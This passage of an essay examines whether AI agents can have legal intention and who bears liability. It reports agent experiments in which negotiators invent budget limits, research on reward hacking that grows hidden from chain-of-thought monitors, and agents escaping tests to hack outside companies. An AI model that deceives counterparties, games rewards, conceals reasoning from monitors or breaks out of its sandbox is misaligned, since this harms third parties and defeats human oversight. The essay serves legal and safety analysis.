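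In the first experiment, the researchers told an agent to build a working server that checked users' identities. Over fifty trials, they obstructed it with missing software, denied file permissions, conflicts over network ports, and a configuration file that became corrupted partway through, varying the order and severity of these problems at random. The agent never switched to a different goal, even when it gave up. It hardly ever just repeated a failed command. It usually tried another method, and often referred to what had gone wrong before.

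The agent succeeded more often when it faced all four problems at once than when the problems were mild. Gervais and Nay think this was because severe problems made small repairs impossible, so the agent had to start again with a different approach, such as another programming language. In several trials that they classed as giving up, the agent had written complete code that met the requirements but could not run in the damaged environment.

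The results show that the agent organised its work around the server, but the server was its assigned task, not a possible side effect. To separate aim from foresight, the experimenters would also have to track an outcome that the agent predicted but was not instructed to cause. Suppose the agent predicts that its first method will delete the log, but that method fails and a second one succeeds without deleting it. An agent that intended only to get the server would now be finished, while one that also intended to delete the log would still have to delete it.

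In the second experiment, Gervais and Nay ran 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence. They told the buyer's agent to minimise cost, keep the terms flexible and get access to the source code. The seller's agent had to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither had a template contract or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically in fewer than half the exchanges allowed. The agents proposed terms that were not in their instructions, opened with extreme demands, and invented budget limits.

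An invented budget limit helps the buyer only if the seller believes it. So if the buyer's agent invented a limit to get a lower price, it meant to get that price by deceiving the seller. But people often mention budgets when they negotiate, and the agent may have been imitating them. To test this, the experimenters could tell the agent that the seller can read its instructions. An agent that was trying to deceive the seller should then stop claiming to have a limit, whereas one that was imitating people might continue.

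*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on AI "scheming" with earlier attempts to teach language to apes, adds that a deceiver must privately represent the truth accurately while misleading someone else. The buyer's agent might not meet this requirement if it treated a limited budget as part of the role it was playing.

Gervais and Nay acknowledge that they tested only some aspects of autonomy and persistence, in controlled conditions, and that their agents do not represent all AI systems. They reported the results without naming the model or giving success rates. The absence of any change of goal does not rule out occasional changes, because an agent that changed its goal 6 per cent of the time would have about a 5 per cent chance of never doing so in fifty independent trials. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, designed and ran the experiments and made the preliminary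 evaluation, with minimal human steering. Gervais and Nay treat this as further evidence of such systems' autonomy, but it also means that readers have to trust one AI system's judgement of another.

### What a machine spends

Posner defined criminal intent partly by the resources a person invests in a forbidden outcome. He was writing about people, but one could apply his account to machines by counting steps, retries, computing time and forgone reward as resources. The account suits machines in one respect, because software can record every step, whereas a court has to reconstruct what a burglar bought and how long he waited.

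The useful measure is the *extra* effort that the assigned task does not explain, like the effort of planting a second bomb under the pilot's seat. Total effort would be weak evidence of intent. If the coding agent takes 400 steps to set up the server and loses the log along the way, it might have taken the same 400 steps if the log had never existed.

Suppose a delivery robot can arrive early by either of two routes. One spares a flower bed, while the other flattens it and uses 1 point more battery power. If the robot repeatedly takes the damaging route, it is using the extra power for something other than punctuality. A robot that merely foresaw the damage would not use extra power for the sake of it. An engineer could raise the extra power required until the robot changed its route. If it changed at about 3 points, then whatever it gained from the damaging route was worth about 3 points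 to it. The engineer would still have to check that this gain was the damage itself and not, say, a smoother surface.

Computing time is harder to interpret than forgone reward. The umbrella thief gives up $5 to make his trip, but an agent may give up nothing by retrying a command a thousand times, unless its training penalised long runs or it has a limited budget. Persistence would be better evidence if the agent had to sacrifice something for it. For example, the engineers could allow it 100 steps when the server needs 90. If it used 20 of them to erase the log and left the server unfinished, it would have given up finishing the server in order to erase the log.

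*Towards Responsible AI* measures how close an agent came to making an outcome as likely as it could. This resembles a measure of effort, but it leaves out what the agent gave up to make the outcome more likely. If the coding agent could set the chance of losing the log anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent and chose 94, that would be more informative about its intention than choosing 94 when the lowest possible figure was 93. But the quickest way to build the server might also be the most likely to destroy the log, and the agent would then get a high score without having made any extra effort to destroy it.

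Omissions are as difficult for this account with machines as with people. If the agent notices that a scheduled update will erase the log, and warns no one because it wants the log gone, it has made no effort to bring about the loss.

### A single score for intentionality

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a Functional Intentionality Test, which combines several kinds of behavioural evidence. Evaluators would give a system a score from 0 to 4 for each of five features:

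- Purpose: it works towards a stable objective.
- Foresight: it anticipates later consequences.
- Volition: it starts actions beyond those the prompt asks for.
- Temporal commitment: it keeps to its plan over time and through interruptions.
- Coherence: its steps and explanations fit together as means and ends.

The average of the five scores places the system at one of five levels, from 0 for an average below 1 to 4 for an average of 3.6 or more. Higher levels call for closer oversight. Chiappetta and Mahari imagine an assistant that drafts and revises commercial contracts with little supervision. They estimate its score at about 3.0, the bottom of level 3, and suggest requiring a lawyer to approve the key clauses.

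Averaging the five scores hides the difference between aim and foresight. Suppose one system scores 4 for purpose and 1 for foresight, while another scores 1 for purpose and 4 for foresight. If each gets a total of 10 for the other three features, both average 3.0. The first pursues its goal with little idea of the consequences, while the second predicts consequences well but has hardly any stable goal.

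A developer could also lower a system's level by making it worse at foreseeing harm. A system with scores of 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3 averages 3.6, which is level 4. If its foresight score fell from 4 to 0, the average would be 2.8, which is level 2, even though the system might well be more dangerous. Chiappetta and Mahari, however, recommend using the separate scores to choose safeguards. For instance, they would consider restricting long tasks for a system with high volition and commitment but limited foresight.

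Even the separate scores for purpose and foresight cannot show whether a system intended a particular outcome, because they describe the system as a whole. The terror bomber and the factory bomber would score highly on both. The coding agent could get a high purpose score for pursuing the server and a high foresight score for predicting the loss of the log, whether or not it wanted to lose the log. Evaluators would have to score its purpose with respect to losing the log.

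Nobody has validated the test. Chiappetta and Mahari call it a measurement proposal and describe its thresholds as provisional. They still need to establish whether different evaluators would give the same system similar scores. They also warn that a system might show these features under evaluation but not in use.

### Written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. If the coding agent wrote that it was deleting the log so that nobody would see what it had done, that would seem to show directly that it intended the concealment. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reports that a reasoning model often spelled out its plans to subvert a task. OpenAI used another model, GPT-4o, to look for reward hacking, which means earning reward by a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. GPT-4o was much better at detecting reward hacking when it could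 read the reasoning than when it had only the actions and outputs.

However, training can teach a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts while it continues to take them. The safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which what the model wrote in its reasoning could affect its reward. According to the passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng 2026), terms related to hacking became 61 per cent less frequent during training. But features of the model's solutions that Google associates with hacking became 26 per cent more common, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. In a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that the pressure on its reasoning caused the change.

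Suppose the number of hacks rose by the same 26 per cent. For every 1,000 hacks at the start, including 112 that the model didn't mention in its reasoning, there would be 1,260 at the end, including about 459 it didn't mention. Unmentioned hacks would have roughly quadrupled, although someone who only counted suspicious words would have thought the model was cheating much less. The model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end. Its reasoning remained useful evidence when it admitted to a shortcut there, but the absence of an admission was poor evidence that it hadn't taken one.

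A model can also learn to write misleading reasoning without direct pressure of this kind. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes experiments in which models trained with a general penalty for departing too far from their original behaviour learned to cheat while writing as if they were solving the problem. An investigator who trusted such reasoning would misidentify the model's aim.

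Written reasoning may become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and how well they can control what they write. Models that are better at predicting text can do more without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase their control over that reasoning. OpenAI considers these abilities imperfect indicators of monitorability, but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

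### Internal activity

Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers its network computes as it works. Activations that represented the loss of the log would be evidence that the coding agent predicted the loss. But the factory bomber also predicts the children's deaths, without aiming at them. To find out whether the agent was aiming at the loss, researchers would need to know how the prediction affected its choice.

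Researchers could test whether the agent intended the loss by weakening its representation of that loss and running it again. If the agent became less likely to delete the folder, the expected loss had probably been a reason *for* deleting it. If it became more likely to delete the folder, it had probably counted the expected loss as a reason against doing so but accepted that loss for the sake of the server. If nothing changed, the prediction may have played no part in the decision. Researchers would have to check that they had not disrupted something else, such as the agent's ability to find the folder.

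*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* suggests a test based on disappointment for model-free agents, which do not predict the results of their actions. The test uses the agent's estimate of how much reward it can still expect. Suppose a flower bed unexpectedly survives a robot's trip across the garden. The robot's estimate should not change if it is rewarded only for arriving early, but should fall by almost 3 if it also gets 3 points for flattening the bed.

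Testing whether a system would score lower without an outcome is similar to Duff's test of whether the action would have failed without it, but it does not separate an aim from a welcome side effect. Suppose a robot gets half a point for flattening a flower bed, but would have crossed the garden anyway to arrive early. It would score lower if the bed survived, but researchers would still need to know whether the half-point affected its choice of route.

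### Intention or only a resemblance?

Gervais and Nay argue that courts have never been able to observe anyone's mind. Courts infer people's intentions from conduct, and they attribute intentions to companies, which have no minds. If an AI system shows the persistence and adaptability from which a court would infer a person's purpose, Gervais and Nay think the court should not dismiss the system's behaviour as merely mechanical.

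A sceptic can reply that persistence is good evidence about people because we already know that they usually persist when they want something. We cannot assume the same about a language model, which may persist because it learned to imitate people who did. *Lessons from a Chimp* accepts that mental terms can sometimes reasonably describe AI behaviour, but urges caution where experiments have not established the internal states those terms imply. *Towards Responsible AI* claims only to find evidence of intention, because its method does not model the agent's beliefs or reasoning. Ward, Yang and colleagues say that their results show intent in a meaningful sense only if one accepts their behavioural definition.

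The sceptic's objection is convincing when the only evidence is a single changed answer or a long series of retries. It is less convincing if experiments show that an expected outcome guides the system's actions, leads it to make further plans, and rules out alternatives that conflict with it. On Bratman's account, these are the roles that make something an intention. Someone who still sees only a resemblance would have to explain what is missing. Consciousness is one candidate, but none of the experiments here tests for it.

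If the coding agent followed its log from folder to folder and sacrificed part of the server to erase it, both sides should expect the agent to try to erase a backup copy next. The engineers would therefore have good reason to protect the backup, whether or not they called the agent's behaviour intentional.

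## Whose intention counts when an AI system does harm?

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, but nobody there had told them to attack another company. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic blamed a mistake in the test setup that had left the models connected to the internet. According to the California Attorney General's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing.

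Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that if you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published accounts, they would read like a criminal indictment. But prosecutors cannot charge an AI agent, and to convict OpenAI they would have to show that the company had the intention the crime requires. The agents may have intended to break in, if that was their means of completing the test, while OpenAI may only have foreseen that such a break-in could happen.

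### Agents without intentions

Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) that AI programs create risks as human agents do but lack intentions. If liability depends on intention, a company might escape it by replacing an employee with a program. For example, an American politician who sues a newspaper for libel has to prove that it knew a story was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. A reporter who invents a story about a bribe knows it is false, but a chatbot may produce the same story without anyone at the company knowing that it exists.

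Ayres and Balkin describe two ways for the law to deal with actors that have no intentions. It can ascribe an intention to them, for instance by presuming that they intend the foreseeable results of their actions. Or it can hold them to a standard of behaviour, usually reasonableness. In practice, the people and companies that design and use AI programs would have to meet these standards. A court would ask whether the chatbot's developer took reasonable care to prevent false accusations, without having to decide what the chatbot intended.

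The House of Lords presumed intention from foreseeable results in *Smith*, the 1960 murder case whose rule Parliament reversed. The presumption is easier to defend when a company only has to pay damages than when someone faces a life sentence. A reasonableness standard avoids the presumption, and it would still work if Ayres and Balkin were wrong about AI programs. If experiments showed that OpenAI's agents intended to break in, a court could still ask whether OpenAI had taken reasonable care to contain them.

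In *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, Bathaee (2018) was more worried that nobody can tell how a system reaches its decisions. Suppose a bank's trading program learns to place orders that push up a share price. A law against market manipulation may require proof that the bank intended this, but its traders may not have known what the program would do. Other legal tests examine the reasons for a decision, which the traders may be unable to give. A court can cross-examine a human trader and read her emails, but it may have no comparable evidence of why a program placed an order. Bathaee expected similar trouble with the discriminatory purpose that plaintiffs such as Helen Feeney must prove in constitutional cases.

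Bathaee proposed a sliding scale. When a program only helps a person decide, courts can apply the usual intent tests to that person. When the program acts alone, liability should depend on how transparent it is, what limits its creators or users placed on it, and how carefully they monitored it.

Many of today's agents write out their reasoning, so they leave more evidence than the systems of 2018 did, although that reasoning can be misleading. Opacity also protects a company less as incidents accumulate, because the company may know that its agents escape from tests even if it cannot explain why. Bathaee's argument is therefore strongest for the first incident of a given kind.

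### Could a court punish the system?

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch considered convicting the AI system itself when no person is culpable and the system has done something that would be a crime if a person did it. To explain how a system could have the necessary mental state, they drew on Bratman's account of intention. Roughly, a system has an outcome as its purpose if it guides its behaviour towards that outcome and adjusts when circumstances change.

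Abbott and Sarch saw some benefits in punishing AI systems. An owner who might lose a valuable system would have a reason to supervise it, and a conviction would publicly condemn what had happened to the victims. But condemning a program that cannot understand why may seem empty, and treating programs as criminals could encourage people to think that programs deserve rights too. They concluded that modest changes to the criminal law for humans, perhaps with wider civil liability, would be better. For example, the law could require a company to name a person responsible for each system.

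The Hugging Face attack supports their conclusion. OpenAI has already decommissioned one of the models involved, a research prototype, according to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026). A court could hardly have done more to the model, so a conviction would have added only condemnation. If the aim is to make owners careful, a fine on the owner is more direct.

### Borrowing the agent's intention

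Gervais and Nay argue that when courts treat an AI system's conduct as intentional, they should attribute it to the people or companies behind the system. In their view, the law has always used intent more to allocate responsibility than to describe someone's state of mind. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed an agreement to sell his farm said he had been joking. The court enforced the sale because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. American statutes also allow software to make binding contracts even when no human reviews them. Gervais and Nay locate the intention in the decision to use the software.

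This works well for contracts, where people mainly need to rely on what the other side appears to agree to. If a buyer's agent accepts a price, the buyer should pay it, even if she would have refused it herself. But as Gervais and Nay point out, the law of agency often binds people to acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. Attribution can therefore establish who has to pay without showing that this person intended anything. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that the plaintiffs in a private lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack assert that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI says the suit is without merit. Even if the plaintiffs are right, it doesn't follow that OpenAI intended the attack.

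Criminal law has a similar rule for companies. In 1909, the US Supreme Court upheld the New York Central railway's conviction for illegal rebates paid by one of its managers. Under federal law, a company can be guilty of a crime that an employee commits as part of his job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the company had told him not to. If an AI agent counted as an employee, Ohm's substitution would be close to a legal argument. The agents were doing a task OpenAI had given them, and they may have broken in to complete it.

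However, the railway's manager could have been convicted himself, so the court had a guilty mind to attribute to the company. With an AI agent, a court would first have to accept that behaving purposefully is enough for guilt. Even if it convicted the company, it would need separate evidence of what an individual executive knew or wanted to convict that executive. For criminal law, Gervais and Nay favour a targeted use of recklessness and of offences that punish endangering others.

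### What the hacking statute requires

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 is the main US law against hacking. It contains several offences, which require different mental states:

| Offence | Required mental state |
|---|---|
| Obtaining information from a computer without authorisation | Intentional access |
| Computer fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud |
| Sending harmful code | Knowing transmission and intentional damage |
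| Recklessly causing damage | Intentional access, and recklessness about the damage |

According to Cohen and colleagues, no court had decided by August 2026 how to apply these requirements when an AI system caused the intrusion. They argue that a company could be liable for reckless damage if it disabled a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit weaknesses in software and left it some internet access. That may well be reckless, but under this offence recklessness covers only the *damage*, and a prosecutor would still have to prove that the company intentionally accessed someone else's computer.

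The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program had spread across the early internet and crashed many computers. He had not meant to crash them, but he had written the program to get into other people's computers, and the court held that prosecutors needed to prove only that he intended the unauthorised access. In a 2021 case, Porsche deliberately sent its customers' cars a software update that caused unintended damage. OpenAI, by contrast, wanted its agents to stay inside the test.

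Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not pursue a charge under the Act as it stands (*The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, 2026). The department's rules support his view, since they require prosecutors to be prepared to prove that the defendant was aware, at the time, of the facts that made the access unauthorised. If nobody at OpenAI knew that its agents were inside Hugging Face's systems, nobody there was aware of those facts.

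Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who advises companies on AI, disagrees. Kajunju argues that only the first company to have such an incident could say it didn't know what its agents might do, and that after several incidents, another intrusion is at least knowing.

This is a good argument that companies now know agents *can* break into an outsider's system, but not that they know agents *will*. That is roughly the difference between recklessness and knowledge. The Act's word "intentionally" is a further obstacle. A Senate committee explained in 1986 that an intentional result "must have been the person's conscious objective", which is close to the narrow view. That explanation is not part of the statute, so a prosecutor could ask a judge to adopt the broad view instead, but would then have to show that the company was virtually certain of the intrusion.

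A company's orders could affect whether it intended the harm. Suppose a firm tells an AI agent with known hacking skills to find out a competitor's prices "whatever it takes". Like robbers who agree to shoot if necessary, the firm may have a conditional intention to hack the competitor if nothing else works. Alston & Bird's lawyers expect courts to ask whether unauthorised access was a sufficiently foreseeable result of such instructions. The firm may also be wilfully blind, which courts can treat as knowledge, if it believes that the agent is very probably hacking the competitor and deliberately avoids confirming it. But it can be wilfully blind to the hacking without aiming at it.

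Intention is easier to prove when a product is designed to gain the access in dispute. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over a browser whose agent shopped in customers' Amazon accounts, even after Amazon had expressly withdrawn permission. The access was clearly deliberate, but the parties disagreed over whether the customers' consent, which Perplexity had, was enough. A judge granted a preliminary injunction, though it was on hold in July 2026 while Perplexity appealed.

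President Trump told the Justice Department in June 2026 to prioritize hacking cases that involve AI. His order did not change the mental states that prosecutors must prove.

### Is the developer like a railway?

Posner denied that railway managers intend the deaths they expect at crossings, and an AI developer could likewise deny intending the intrusions it expects from its agents. Suppose the developer runs 50,000 tests a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance that an agent will intrude into an outsider's system. It should expect about five intrusions a year. If the risks are independent, the chance of a year with none is less than 1 per cent, so the developer has the same kind of statistical knowledge as the managers.

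Like the managers, the developer gains nothing from the harm. OpenAI would have learned as much about its models' abilities if they had never left the test. It did want them to hack *something*, which may seem to bring it closer to the intruders than the managers are to killers, but hacking a practice target with its owner's permission is lawful. Under the doctrine of transferred intent, a man who shoots at one person and hits another is as guilty as if he had hit his target, but only if his original intention was unlawful. OpenAI is therefore more like someone on a shooting range whose bullet hits a passer-by.

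The developer may differ from the managers in its precautions, because the managers leave out only precautions that would cost more than the harm they prevent. Suppose one test in 10,000 leads to an intrusion and the average loss from an intrusion is $2 million, so the expected loss from each test is $200. If isolating a test from the internet costs $500, the developer can defend itself in the same way as the managers. If it costs $20, leaving the connection open is negligent, and continuing to do so over 50,000 tests, after several intrusions, begins to resemble the conduct of the bottling company that knowingly sold contaminated bottles. The developer would then be seriously at fault for recklessness, but it would still not be aiming at an intrusion.

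The risks are also less independent than those at railway crossings. A death at one crossing hardly changes the estimated risk at another, but two tests may share the same faulty barrier. Once an agent has found a way through, the chance that the next agent will escape could rise from one in 10,000 to one in two, or higher. A developer that knows this and runs the next test anyway has more than statistical knowledge, like a manager who knows that the gate at one particular crossing is stuck open. If the agent is virtually certain to get out and enter an outsider's system, the developer intends the intrusion on the broad view, though not on the narrow one.

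So it matters what OpenAI's staff noticed. The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff who missed the signs were at most careless. If staff saw that the agents were inside someone else's system and let them continue, they would be more like the train driver who sees a man on the line and doesn't brake. If they let the agents continue *because* the intrusion was producing useful results, the intrusion would have become a means to their end, and they would intend it even on the narrow view.

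Finally, an agent, unlike a train, can act on a plan, and it may break into a system to complete its task. A developer might therefore blame the agent, as authorities who refuse a ransom can blame the terrorists for killing their hostages. But courts cannot punish the agent, and the developer created it and gave it the task. Past safety records are also less reliable when an agent looks for ways around obstacles, because a barrier that contained last year's model may not contain a newer one.

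A developer that knows only that some of its systems will sometimes do harm does not intend that harm on the narrow view, or on a broad view that considers each test separately. It could still deserve severe punishment if it ignored cheap precautions.

### Laws that do not depend on intention

Legislators can avoid most of these difficulties by requiring a mental state other than intention, or none. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless". He then announced a bill that would make AI companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (Roll Call, 2026). *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham,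 2026) reports that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced the bill, which would impose criminal and civil liability for hacking by AI agents.

The Taiwanese journalist 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a US Senate bill on AI agent liability would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. A developer would be liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking, and failed to take reasonable precautions against it. Leading developers measure this capability themselves, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. Most cases against them would then depend on whether their precautions were reasonable.

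That would remove the need to prove anyone wanted an intrusion. But "should have known" describes negligence, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Posner's warning about punishing careless drivers applies here, since severe penalties for honest mistakes could lead companies to give up useful security tests. Requiring recklessness for prison and only negligence for damages would reduce that danger.

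Under strict liability, the injured person doesn't have to prove any fault. *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, by LaCasse, reports that Ohm recommended it for serious physical injuries and deaths connected with AI cyberattacks. Bathaee had argued against strict liability for AI in general. Strict liability is supposed to encourage people to take precautions or to decide how much financial risk to accept, and he thought they could do neither if they couldn't foresee what a system would do.

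Bathaee's objection is weaker when the total harm is predictable. A developer that expects its tests to cause five intrusions a year, at $2 million each, can set aside $10 million or buy insurance without knowing how any of them will happen. If it cannot afford that, the tests may not be worth their cost to everyone else. The objection is still serious for new kinds of harm, for which nobody has figures.

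The law on dangerous animals offers a compromise between these positions. Under the traditional American rule, someone who keeps a dog is strictly liable for a bite if he knew or had reason to know that the dog was unusually dangerous, often because it had bitten someone before. This resembles Kajunju's argument that only the first company could claim ignorance. Kajunju seems right that such knowledge creates responsibility, but the owner can be responsible for the next bite without intending it.

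Other proposals rely on product liability or on a specific duty to third parties. Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin want to classify AI systems as products, according to Hawley's office (*Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*). A court could then examine whether a system's design was defective. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that Transformer describes in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Its drafters will need to specify whether they mean the developer's intention or the model's, because a model may deliberately do something that its developer never wanted.

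California is already relying on laws of this kind. Its attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 for public nuisance and unfair business practices, calling the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". He does not have to prove that OpenAI wanted its agents to attack anyone. He is asking for penalties of $2,500 per violation and an order to stop the practices (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. California has also passed a law that generally prevents defendants in civil cases from escaping liability solely because an AI system acted autonomously.

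The European Union removed part of an intent requirement while drafting its AI Act. The European Commission's 2021 proposal would have banned certain subliminal techniques that a system used "in order to" distort people's behaviour in harmful ways. The final Act, adopted in 2024, also covers deceptive and manipulative techniques. Its ban applies if the techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. Suppose a company trains an AI sales assistant to sell as many loans as possible, and the assistant learns to frighten elderly customers into borrowing money they cannot repay. The ban could apply even if the company did not want this.

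Even so, intention matters under the Act, which covers only techniques that are subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive". The company could argue that nobody chose to frighten the customers, and a regulator might reply that the assistant did. According to the Act's preamble, the company need not intend the harm. But regulators may be unable to assume an intention to distort behaviour if the cause was outside the system and the company could not reasonably have foreseen or controlled it. This implies that they can sometimes assume the intention when the company could have foreseen the distortion, which is close to the presumption that Ayres and Balkin describe.
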